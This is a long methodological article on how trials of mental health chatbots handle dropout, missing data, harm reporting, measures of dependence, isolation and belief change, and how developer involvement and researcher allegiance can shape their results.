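About a fifth of participants drop out of chatbot trials. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 trials published up to June 2022 and found that 21.8% of participants in the chatbot groups dropped out. Dropout was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. Gong and colleagues, whose search ran to February 2026, found an average of 22%.

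Trials of mental health apps in general lose slightly more participants. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) examined 169 trials in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* and found average losses of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups, although the final measurement came after only about six weeks on average. Individual trials vary widely. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports attrition from 5.3% to 87% among trials of culturally adapted digital programmes.

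Differential attrition, a difference in dropout between the groups, can undo the balance that random assignment created. In Jabir and colleagues' review, the odds of dropping out were 1.33 times as high in chatbot groups as in control groups in the longer trials (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.65) and 1.22 times as high in the shorter trials (0.99 to 1.50, which just includes no difference). *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in completion across 11 trials, but the margin of error was wide.

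Zhang and colleagues report much larger gaps in two trials of generative chatbots, with differential attrition of 34% and 24%. They compare these figures with a 15% limit set by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US programme that rates education research.

More people dropped out of the control groups than the chatbot groups. The gap of 24% comes from a trial of a chatbot called XiaoE. According to Huang and colleagues, 44 of the 49 chatbot users stayed, but only 32 of the 49 controls did. The gap of 34% comes from the trial of 124 parents in Hong Kong, which compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. Huang and colleagues list 62 chatbot users and 41 controls in its results. If the groups started out equal in size, the chatbot group lost nobody and the control group lost 21 of 62, or 34%.

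### Why dependence can look like success

If the people a chatbot harms are the ones who drop out of a trial, the chatbot looks safer than it is. The evidence on who drops out is mixed. Jabir and colleagues found no personal characteristic that reliably predicted dropout. But in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, the 51 who had left by the one-month follow-up had started with a higher average depression score than those who stayed (9.57 compared with 7.03) and more anxiety. The chatbot group lost significantly more people than the control group. The researchers did not ask people why they left, so it is unclear whether the chatbot made them feel worse, bored them or had nothing to do with their leaving.

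Some trials require participants who get worse to leave. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, the protocol for a trial of a Canadian mental health website, excludes people at risk of suicide at the start and withdraws participants who report suicidal thoughts at any of six follow-ups between weeks 4 and 24. These people may well need more help than a website can give. But unless the researchers count each withdrawal as a bad outcome, the final averages will come only from people who never reported suicidal thoughts during follow-up.

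Dropout can hide deterioration, but it can also make dependence look more common than it is. People who need the chatbot every evening have a strong reason to stay in the trial, especially if leaving means losing access. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot. Ten become dependent and all of them stay. Ten others deteriorate, and six of those leave, along with 14 people who had no problems. Of the 80 who remain, four (5%) have deteriorated and ten (12.5%) are dependent, although the true rate of each was 10%.

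A trial that measured dependence would therefore overestimate it slightly. In a trial that didn't measure it, the ten dependent users would show up only as higher retention and daily use. Gong and colleagues, for example, list one trial's average of 25.5 interactions a day as a sign of intensive engagement. (Zhang and colleagues report 25.5 as the total number of sessions in the week-long XiaoE trial, so it may not be a daily figure.) Heavy use might mean that a chatbot is helpful or that people can't stop using it, and a count of interactions can't distinguish the two.

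Developers may also design chatbots around whatever keeps people in trials. Huang and colleagues found that participants using chatbots the reviewers had rated as emotionally responsive had about three times the odds of completing the programme as control groups did. Less responsive chatbots showed no clear difference from controls. The reviewers call this result exploratory. Warm, attentive replies may keep people in treatment long enough for it to work, but they probably also encourage attachment.

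### The best and worst cases

A reader can calculate how much the people who dropped out could change a trial's result. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 20 drop out of the chatbot group and five drop out of the control group. Four of the remaining people in each group have deteriorated. The observed rates are 5.0% (4 of 80) for the chatbot and 4.2% (4 of 95) for the control, so the chatbot looks about as safe as the alternative.

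The worst case for the chatbot assumes that all 20 of its missing users deteriorated and none of the missing controls did, and the best case assumes the reverse.

| | Chatbot group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still in the trial | 4 of 80 (5.0%) | 4 of 95 (4.2%) | 0.8 points more with the chatbot |
| Worst case | 24 of 100 (24%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 points more with the chatbot |
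| Best case | 4 of 100 (4%) | 9 of 100 (9%) | 5 points fewer with the chatbot |

The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a 5-point reduction in deterioration to a 20-point increase, even before allowing for chance. Neither extreme is likely, so it is more useful to ask how many of the missing people would have to be harmed to change the conclusion. If eight of the 20 missing chatbot users had deteriorated and none of the missing controls had, the totals would be 12 and 4, a statistically significant difference on a standard chi-squared test. Whether eight out of 20 is believable depends on why people left.

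The distance between the best and worst cases is 25 percentage points, the sum of the two groups' losses (20% and 5%). It would be the same if both groups lost 12.5%, and the missing people could still differ, with harmed users leaving one group and bored controls leaving the other. At the average rates in Kraiss and colleagues' review, the distance would be about 52 points. In the Therabot trial, which lost seven of its 210 participants, it would be about 7 points.

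### What imputation can and cannot repair

Sixteen of the 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review analysed only the people who completed the trial. The others used intention-to-treat analysis, which also counts the people who dropped out. Researchers then have to estimate, or impute, a final score for anyone who didn't answer the final questionnaire.

When a participant drops out, a simple way to fill in the missing score is to reuse their last recorded one, which assumes that nothing changed after they left. A better method, multiple imputation, predicts the missing score from what the researchers know about the person, such as their age, earlier scores and assigned group. It repeats the prediction many times with some random variation, so that the final margin of error reflects the uncertainty about the missing score.

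Multiple imputation works well if people with the same recorded information are equally likely to leave whether or not they later got worse. If people who start out more depressed are more likely to drop out, as in the trial of topic-based chatbots, imputation can correct for that because the researchers have everyone's starting score. It can also use weekly scores that show someone getting worse before they left.

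But imputation can't detect a change that left no trace in the data. If two people have identical scores in week two, and one has a crisis in week three and leaves, the method will give that person a score like the other's. In the invented trial, a model based on the 80 remaining users would predict about one deterioration among the 20 missing ones, even if the true number were six.

Imputation also cannot supply an outcome that the researchers never measured. If nobody in the trial answered questions about dependence, there are no scores from which to predict the missing ones. The same is true of people excluded by the entry rules. If no participants have had psychosis, the trial contains no information about how such people would respond.

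Researchers can test how much their result depends on the assumption by repeating the analysis with more pessimistic ones, for example that missing chatbot users deteriorated three times as often as those who stayed. In the invented trial, three of the 20 missing users would then have deteriorated, bringing the chatbot group's total to 7%, against about 4% in the control group.

Contacting the people who left is better still. If the researchers phoned the 20 missing chatbot users, reached 15 and learned that three had deteriorated, only five people in each group would remain unknown. The chatbot group's deterioration rate could then be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 8 higher than the other group's, instead of from 5 lower to 20 higher. The researchers could also ask the people they reached whether they had stopped using the chatbot, and why.

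## What the trials measure and which harms they record

A trial could run for a year, admit people at high risk and keep every participant, and still find only the harms its researchers looked for. Trial reports list the outcomes in their methods section, and many trials also list them in a public registry. A reader can find the gaps by taking one harm at a time and asking whether any listed outcome would change if it happened.

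A trial that uses the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 would count a participant as a success if they felt much less depressed by week eight, even if they were also talking to the chatbot until two in the morning and had stopped returning friends' calls. The PHQ-9 has one question about sleep, which could add at most 3 points to the total, and better answers to the other eight questions would easily outweigh that. The GAD-7 has no question about contact with friends.

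Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 measured depression with the PHQ-9 and 21 measured anxiety with the GAD-7. Most of the others used similar questionnaires. The review covers only depression and anxiety, so some of these trials may also have measured loneliness.

### How often researchers report harms

An adverse event is any unwanted health event during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials reported no systematic safety monitoring or adverse-event data. Some of those teams may have monitored participants without publishing the results, since ethics committees often ask for a safety plan, but readers can't tell which ones did. A statement that nobody reported an adverse event is almost as hard to interpret, because staff may have asked every participant every week or may have relied on participants to email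 them about problems.

Studies of generative chatbots report even less about harms. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examined 21 studies and found that only two, the Therabot trial and the trial of generative Woebot, formally monitored adverse events. None of the 21 defined what would count as an adverse event. Many were early feasibility studies, which partly explains these omissions. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* covers 20 studies, only three of which mentioned potential harms.

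The problem extends beyond chatbots. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that 55 of 171 trials reported adverse events. Trials of people with schizophrenia were more likely to report them, which suggests that researchers look for harm where they already expect it. Of the 37 studies reviewed in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions for young people monitored and reported on adverse events and harms?*, 12 described how they assessed adverse events.

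Adverse-event reporting may be improving slowly. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found minimal evidence that app trials had improved overall. But adverse-event reporting was one of the few areas with some progress since 2011, according to Social Care Today's *better studies of mental health apps needed* (2025).

Even careful monitoring can miss slow harms, because the usual definition of an adverse event comes from medicine. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* quotes the international guidelines for clinical trials, which define such an event as an "untoward medical occurrence". A fading friendship or a growing reluctance to spend an evening without the chatbot doesn't sound medical, so staff have little reason to record such changes unless the protocol names them as harms.

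An open question can pick up some harms that a standard questionnaire would miss. In *USleep*, a trial of audio programmes for people who slept badly, researchers asked participants to describe any lasting negative effects. Twelve people, 3.6% of those who had downloaded the app, reported one. Their complaints included itchy ears, boredom and relying on the app to fall asleep when it wasn't necessary. The person who relied on the app might still have scored well on a sleep questionnaire. But people can report a harm in this way only if they recognise it and connect it with the app.

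### What deterioration rates can show

The easiest harm to count is deterioration, because the trial already has the symptom scores. Scores drift up and down by themselves, so researchers need a threshold that random variation seldom crosses. One common method, the Reliable Change Index, uses the standard deviation of the scores and the questionnaire's reliability r, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how consistently it measures:

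threshold = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

With an SD of 5 points and a reliability of 0.84, the threshold is 5.5 points, so a person's PHQ-9 score would have to rise by at least 6 points to count as deterioration. The maximum score is 27, so the trial could not count anyone who starts at 22 or more as deteriorated.

The threshold for counting worsening symptoms as harm can change the reported rate several times over. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment and Mental Health* describes a trial with 1,045 participants. After eight weeks, depression had worsened by a clinically important amount in 7.9% of the app group and 13% of the control group. Counting worsening of any size raised the rates to 27.6% and 44.4%. At the follow-up assessment, the researchers had adverse-event data for only 40% of the app group and 59% of the control group.

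The pooled evidence on deterioration is fairly reassuring. In their 2024 review, Linardon and colleagues calculated a deterioration rate of 6.7% across 13 groups of app users (confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). The odds ratio for deterioration in app groups compared with control groups was 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01). If 8% of a control group deteriorated, that ratio would mean that 6.4% of the app group did (5.1% to 8.1%). The data are therefore consistent with a modest protective effect or no effect, and any increase would probably be small.

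Older evidence from online therapy programmes is consistent with this. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* combined individual records from 3,805 people and found clinically significant deterioration in 5.8% of those who followed a programme and 9.1% of controls. For comparison, *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* gives a range of roughly 3% to 10% for patients in psychotherapy. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, although many studies did not report adverse events at all.

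These results come more from structured self-help than from open-ended conversation, and trials that publish deterioration rates may differ from those that don't. The results also depend on self-reports. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 chatbot trials to be at high risk of bias, most often because of how the trials measured outcomes. As in the Therabot trial, participants usually rate their own symptoms and know whether they have the chatbot, so hope or disappointment can bias their answers.

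A very small bias of this kind could account for an odds ratio like Linardon's. In a hypothetical trial, PHQ-9 scores improve by 2.6 points on average in both groups, with an SD of 5, and a worsening of at least 5 points counts as deterioration. If the changes follow a bell curve, 6.4% of people would deteriorate. If app users then understated their symptoms by half a point, their recorded rate would fall to 5.3% and the odds ratio would be 0.81. A real half-point benefit would produce the same numbers. Interviews by clinicians who don't know which group a person is in could help to distinguish bias from benefit, and Sohn and colleagues recommend clinician-rated outcomes. Self-report is still useful because nobody else knows how hopeless a person feels.

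None of this evidence shows whether users became dependent on the app. If their depression scores stayed low, the odds ratio would be the same whether none or half of them had come to need the app every night.

### When engagement is a good sign and when it is a warning

Researchers may also record a possible warning sign and report it as a benefit. Psychologists call the bond and shared sense of purpose between patient and therapist the therapeutic alliance, and in human therapy a stronger alliance tends to go with better results. Researchers now measure the alliance between users and chatbots too. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, Therabot users reported a moderate alliance, and users of the chatbot XiaoE reported a stronger one than people who read an e-book.

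A dependence questionnaire treats much the same feelings as signs of dependence. The LLM-D12, a 12-item scale, includes the statements "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A therapy trial would count agreement with the second statement as a benefit. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports a scalability coefficient of 0.64 for that item, which means that it fitted well with the others (0.5 is already strong by convention). This shows that people who feel less alone also tend to agree with the other statements, but it can't show that feeling less alone is bad for them.

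In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate heavy reliance from its consequences. They analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out role-play. At least one behaviour related to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, appeared in 63.2% of the histories, while signs of harm appeared in 10.5%. A trial that counted every such behaviour as harm would therefore greatly overstate the harm.

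The 10.5% figure may understate slow harms. Among the 63 people whose histories had usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day, and a transcript shows a lost friendship only if the user mentions it. The donors were also volunteers, so neither percentage applies to users in general.

A second measurement can often show which reading is more likely.

| Observation | As a success | As a warning | What would help to tell |
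|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | The person is practising new skills | The person can't stop | Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep |
| Strong bond | Trust makes difficult exercises easier | The chatbot is replacing people | Contact with friends and family |
| Wanting to continue | The chatbot is useful | Being without it is distressing | Mood and daily life during a planned break |
| Feeling less lonely | Comfort gives the person confidence to go out | Comfort removes the reason to go out | A record of time spent with others |

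### Measuring dependence and problematic use

Researchers have many dependence questionnaires. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many had adapted scales for social media, smartphones or computers. One study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

Typical items cover loss of control and distress. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses a scale adapted from one for smartphones, on which people report whether they have tried and failed to cut down and whether they feel "anxious and upset" when they can't use AI. Other scales suit students better than people looking for comfort. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes the AIDep-22, which has items about delegating academic work. A lonely pensioner could score low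 on those items even if they were very attached to a companion chatbot.

To validate a scale, researchers check that its items group together as intended, that answers are consistent and that scores correlate with related problems. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college students*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 students who felt highly dependent on AI, drafted 51 items and cut them to 20 after testing them on 547 students. The final items form four groups: uncontrollable use, withdrawal symptoms (feeling bad when the AI is unavailable), mood modification (using it to feel better) and negative impact on life.

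The four groups mean different things. In a further sample of 892 students, depression correlated at 0.54 with negative impact and 0.41 with withdrawal, but only 0.27 with mood modification. Therapy chatbots are also meant to improve mood. Reporting only the total would therefore combine a likely benefit with two likely harms, so trials should report the groups separately.

Dagnino and colleagues found this sort of mixing in several scales. One scale combined involuntary use with calling ChatGPT an intimate friend, and another had a factor labelled "functional dependence" that mostly measured trust in the AI's answers. The reviewers also point out that many scales copy their criteria from gambling or gaming and so assume that AI dependence works the same way, which nobody has established.

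Another difficulty is that few people score high on dependence scales. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence in a four-week trial with a "craving" subscale written for dependence on other people. The average starting score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. An average can stay this low even if a few people become very attached. Counting how many people rise by a set amount is more informative, but some scales, such as the eight-item one in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, have no cut-off for a worrying score.

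Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, because the questions make little sense to someone who has not used the assigned chatbot. Their baseline therefore includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

The same difficulty affects the control group. People on a waitlist can't crave a chatbot they have never used, so comparing craving scores would prove very little. Researchers can instead compare consequences that both groups can report, such as lost sleep, missed work and neglected friends. They can also give the control group a different activity and ask how much people would miss it.

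Usage logs avoid some of the errors that memory and embarrassment introduce into self-reports. They can show that someone's sessions are getting longer or happening more often at night. But time spent is a weak indicator of dependence. Among the students in Chen and colleagues' validation sample, self-reported usage time correlated at 0.30 with the dependence score, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. Logs from the trial's own app also miss any use of other chatbots.

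Transcripts contain more information. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available AI models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 behaviours related to overreliance, although some of those behaviours came from only a few users. But participants would have to agree to let researchers analyse very private conversations, and those with the most to hide might refuse.

The most direct sign of emotional dependence is distress when the chatbot is unavailable. In questionnaires, people usually have to imagine this. In one item from *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), they say whether losing contact with the AI "would not cause me any emotional distress". People may predict their feelings badly, particularly if they have never gone a day without the chatbot.

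Real losses of access provide better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of users whose companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Some described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. A trial could reproduce a mild version by pausing access for a week and asking about mood, sleep and urges to use the chatbot every day. (Kirk and colleagues' trial used a behavioural test based on saying goodbye.)

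A planned pause has weaknesses too, because people know it will end and can use ChatGPT in the meantime. Researchers therefore need to ask participants about substitutes. It is also normal to miss a useful tool, so it helps to have an active control group give up its workbook or word game for the same week to show how much distress an ordinary loss causes. Participants who rely on the chatbot for support would need a person to call.

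### Measuring isolation

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact separately. They measured loneliness with the ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale with eight items about feeling isolated or disconnected. The average starting score was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, so scores could rise or fall. A loneliness scale is therefore more likely than a dependence scale to detect a change in the average.

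The loneliness scale is less useful for showing why a person's score changed. Chen and colleagues used a three-item version that includes the question "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Someone with a companion chatbot might truthfully answer "never" even after they had stopped seeing friends.

Fang and colleagues measured social contact with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. One item asks how many friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month, with answers from none to nine or more. Someone who used to meet three friends every week and now meets each of them once a month would give the same answer as before. The scale is therefore useful for finding people with hardly any contacts, but rather insensitive to gradual withdrawal.

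Other questionnaires rely on people to judge the change themselves. Chen and colleagues used a scale that includes the item "I have noticed that my connection with offline friends has decreased". People who have drifted away from friends slowly may not have noticed, and people who worry about AI may blame it for a month when they happened to see friends less.

A daily diary is more precise. For one week every few months, participants could record each evening how long they had spent with other people and how many people they had called or messaged. Phone records can add a count of calls and messages that doesn't depend on memory, but they omit meetings in person and don't distinguish close friends from other contacts. With the participant's permission, researchers could also ask a friend or relative about the participant's social contact. The most isolated participants may have nobody to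 nominate, which is worth recording at the start.

### Measuring changes in belief

Measurement is least developed for belief distortion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes 119 articles, 36 on dependence and only seven on psychosis. It describes the work on psychosis as heavily conceptual.

People don't recognize their own false beliefs as false, so psychologists ask how convinced they are of a belief, how much they think about it and how much it distresses them. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire suitable for the general population, measures these for 21 unusual ideas. Many of its questions begin "Do you ever", so the answers may hardly change over a few months. It also covers general themes such as persecution, so it could miss a growing but mistaken certainty that a particular colleague is hostile.

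A trial could also track participants' personal beliefs. At the start, each participant would write down a few important beliefs about their work, health or relationships and rate their confidence in each from 0 to 100. They would repeat the ratings every week or two and note any important new beliefs. If average confidence rose from 60 to 80 in the chatbot group and from 60 to 65 in the control group, the chatbot would be the likely cause of the extra 15-point rise, because participants were assigned to the groups at random.

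Greater confidence may be justified. The colleague may really be hostile, and a good therapist sometimes helps a patient to trust their own judgement. Participants would therefore also need to give their reasons and say what would change their mind. Raters who don't know who was given the chatbot could then judge how well the reasons support the belief. This takes time, and raters will sometimes disagree. The repeated questions might also make people think more critically, which could reduce the effect in both groups.

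Frequent ratings matter because nobody knows how fast such changes happen. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an opinion article, describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards questionable convictions over days or weeks. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which delusions, suicidal thoughts and other problems appeared after anywhere from less than 48 hours to months of use. Journalists pick striking cases, so these reports can't show how common such problems are. But a trial that measures beliefs only at the start and at week eight could miss an episode that began and ended in between.

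### A short set of outcomes to add

A trial could cover all three slow harms with a fairly small set of additions.

| Harm | What to measure | When | In the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | People whose PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score worsens beyond a threshold set in advance | Every assessment | The same |
| Emotional dependence | Craving or withdrawal items; daily mood during a one-week pause | Monthly; pause near the end | A pause from the control activity |
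| Problematic use | Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, neglected duties; use logs | Monthly | Sleep and duties |
| Isolation | ULS-8; a one-week diary of contact with people | Start, then every three months | The same |
| Belief distortion | Confidence in personal beliefs, with reasons | Every week or two | The same |
| Anything unexpected | An open question about unwanted changes | Monthly | The same |

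Both groups should also report their use of any other chatbot, or researchers may unknowingly compare two groups of ChatGPT users.

Measuring more outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. With six independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a trial of a chatbot that had no effect on any of them would still have about a 26% chance of finding at least one significant difference, in either direction. Researchers can name one harm as the main safety outcome in advance and use the others to decide what to study further. Long questionnaires may also make people drop out, so researchers could give the diary and the belief ratings to a random subset of participants, though this would widen the margin of error.

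Trials of human therapy already actively look for harms. In the protocol for *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, therapists check for adverse events at weekly meetings, and the researchers check again three months after treatment. Patients also complete the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which covers unwanted effects of therapy and has a group of items on dependency. The questionnaire would need only small wording changes for use with a chatbot.

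CONSORT Harms 2022 gives more detailed rules for reporting harms in randomized trials than the general CONSORT checklist. Researchers should define each harm they planned to measure and say how and when they assessed it. They should also explain how they found any other harms and how they chose which to report. They should give the number of participants each figure is based on and state explicitly if they observed no harms.

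*Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* notes that many trials still fall short in reporting harms. *Incremental efficacy systematic review and meta-analysis of psilocybin-for-depression RCTs* rated harm reporting in nine trials of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, and classed six as low or very low. Nearly all of them reported deaths and serious adverse events, but almost none defined an adverse event or gave the number of people behind each count.

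## Who pays for the trials and who runs them

The people who design chatbot trials often have a stake in the result, either as employees of the company that sells the chatbot or as academics who helped to build it. They decide how long the trial lasts, what the control group gets and which harms the questionnaires cover. Even if they are honest, they can design a trial that is unlikely to find a harm that develops slowly.

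### How a stake can shape a trial

The choice of comparison group can largely determine a trial's result. O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewed trials of two meditation apps, Headspace and Calm. In one trial, researchers assigned 994 adults with signs of compulsive internet use to a daily mindfulness podcast, a muscle relaxation podcast or a waitlist. Mindfulness reduced anxiety and depression more than the waitlist did, but no more than muscle relaxation. If the researchers had used only one of these comparisons, their choice would have determined whether they reported a benefit.

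In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Woebot's makers compared its generative and rule-based versions to isolate the effect of adding generative AI. That is a sensible aim, but everyone in the trial had a Woebot chatbot, so if both versions had made people equally dependent, the groups would not have differed in dependence.

Developers naturally measure what they are trying to improve. The Woebot team measured satisfaction, engagement and users' bond with the chatbot, and monitored adverse events. After the trial, the team read all 2,207 of the generative version's replies, checking for advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. Every reply passed, including one the team flagged as undesirable, which told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".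 None of these checks covered attachment, so a warm reply that deepened a user's reliance on the chatbot could have passed too.

Deadlines affect the length of a trial in a similar way. A company that needs evidence for customers or investors this year is unlikely to choose a two-year trial.

The developer usually holds the usage logs as well. Of the 14 Headspace trials that O'Daffer and colleagues found, seven relied on usage data from the company's systems, three relied on participants' accounts of how much they had used the app, and four did not report use. If a company shares only averages, outside researchers can't see who is using the product heavily. An average of 15 minutes a day across 100 users could mean that everyone spent 15 minutes, or that 95 people spent about nine and a half minutes and five spent two hours.

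### Funding, employment and authorship

The risks depend on how a developer is involved in a trial. If a company pays for a trial but university researchers run it, the main danger is that the company influences the design or delays an unwelcome result. If the company's employees write the report, they also choose how to analyse the data and describe the findings. Academics who test their own chatbot may receive no company money, but a good result still helps their careers, and they may later sell the chatbot.

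| Trial | Who made the chatbot | Who ran the trial | Stake in a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Woebot | Woebot Health | Woebot Health, which paid for the trial and employed all 15 authors | Financial |
| Therabot | A team at Dartmouth | The same team | Professional, and financial if Therabot is ever sold |
| Fang and colleagues' four-week trial | OpenAI | Researchers at MIT and OpenAI | Financial for the OpenAI researchers |
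| Kirk and colleagues' trial | The researchers, who adjusted an existing language model | A team backed by the UK government | No product to sell |

Four trials can illustrate these arrangements but can't show how common each one is. Reviews of chatbot trials don't always include this information. The main table in Sohn and colleagues' review lists the length, chatbot and questionnaires for each of 39 trials, but not who paid for the trial or whether the developer took part. There seems to be no published count of these arrangements for chatbot trials alone.

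The closest available figures to conversational AI cover digital health as a whole. *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, a 2026 preprint, combined 29 earlier reviews of programmes for mental health, sleep, nutrition and maternal health. Developers were directly involved in 73% of its 229 trials. The odds of a statistically significant result were 1.23 times as high in those trials as in independent ones (confidence interval 1.16 to 1.31). If half of the independent trials had significant results, about 55% of the trials involving developers would.

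That interval looks too narrow for 229 trials, probably because the analysis weighted each trial by its number of participants. If each trial counted once, and about half had significant results, the interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 2.2, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The preprint also found that developers' trials had 2.47 times the odds of being preregistered, meaning that researchers publicly recorded their plans in advance.

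The Headspace trials show why it isn't enough to ask who paid.

| What O'Daffer and colleagues checked | Headspace trials (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Declared a conflict of interest involving the app company | 7 |
| Stated that there was no conflict | 4 |
| Had no conflict-of-interest statement | 3 |
| Received no funding from Headspace | 13 (1 unclear) |
| Received free premium access from Headspace | 10 (1 unclear) |
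| Had company staff as co-authors and in the data analysis | 2 |
| Preregistered | 5 |

Almost all of these trials had independent funding, but two had company staff among their authors. Ten received free access to the product and only seven declared a conflict of interest, so at least three received free access without declaring a conflict. Free access is a modest favour and may not bias the results of any single trial, but it does affect which products researchers study. O'Daffer and colleagues think it helps explain why they found 14 trials of Headspace and only one of Calm.

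Developers are less prominent in some other fields. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* reviewed 45 trials, of which 26 had public funding and only five had industry or private funding. Researchers declared a conflict of interest in six trials, mostly because they were involved with the app's developer. The 73% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to every kind of digital treatment, including chatbots.

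### The allegiance effect

Psychotherapy researchers have long worried about a similar problem that has little to do with money. They use "allegiance" to mean a researcher's belief that a particular treatment is better than others, and "allegiance effect" to mean the tendency of such researchers to find larger benefits from that treatment.

In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015), Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues examined 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials. They looked for signs of allegiance, such as an author who had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio for trials with an allied researcher by the odds ratio for the other trials, so a result above 1 meant allied researchers had found a larger benefit. The overall ratio was 1.31 (confidence interval 1.03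 to 1.66).

To compare this with the effect sizes in chatbot trials, one can convert it to standard deviations:

ln(1.31) × √3 / π ≈ 0.15 SD

Sohn and colleagues found that chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.31 SD across the trials. A bias of 0.15 SD in every trial would account for about half of that benefit.

The true share could be much smaller. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which many therapy chatbots deliver, the ratio was only 1.07 (0.85 to 1.34), or about 0.04 SD. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, researchers without allegiance found the larger benefit. Dragioti and colleagues also excluded web-based treatments, so their results may not apply to chatbots.

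The ratio was more worrying, at 2.39, when a researcher had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, although this estimate came from only six meta-analyses and had a wide interval (1.15 to 4.99). A team that tests a chatbot it built has similar control over the treatment.

Some researchers think that much of the allegiance effect is real, because enthusiasts deliver their favourite therapy better. The data partly support this idea, since the ratio was 1.54 in trials where nobody checked how well therapists had followed the treatment and 0.99 in trials where somebody did. The explanation is less convincing for a chatbot, because the software is the same whoever runs the trial, but its developers may be quicker to fix faults or help confused users.

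*Replication initiatives will not salvage the trustworthiness of psychology* cites a far larger estimate, that allegiance accounts for 69% of the effect size in psychotherapy studies. Even a link that strong would not prove bias, because researchers may come to favour a treatment after seeing it work.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas at the expense of objectivity, so it need not involve any attempt to mislead. One remedy is to have supporters of each treatment plan and supervise their own side of the trial. A chatbot developer could go further and ask a sceptic to choose the questions about harm. Dragioti and colleagues compared the main outcome of each meta-analysis, not harms, so their results don't show whether researchers with an allegiance also find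 fewer harms.

### Trials that never appear

Publication bias arises when researchers are more likely to publish some results than others. Suppose that a chatbot improves depression by 0.2 SD and that many teams test it with 50 people per group. Their estimates would vary widely by chance, and only about 17% of the trials would find a significant benefit. If only those trials were published, their average effect would be 0.50 SD. With 500 people per group, nearly 90% of trials would find a significant benefit, and the published average would be 0.21 SD.

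Publication bias tends to make small trials look more successful than large ones. Sohn and colleagues checked for this pattern with Egger's test and found it for depression (p = 0.002) but not clearly for anxiety (p = 0.098). They caution that the test is less accurate when results vary as much between trials as these did.

Small trials may also have found larger benefits partly because their participants had more room to improve, which could produce the pattern even if no trials are missing. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.64 SD in trials of people with a clinical condition but by only 0.07 SD in trials of people without significant symptoms. The ten clinical trials each had at most 210 participants, while the three largest trials that measured depression, with 700 to 1,489 participants, were all in the non-clinical group.

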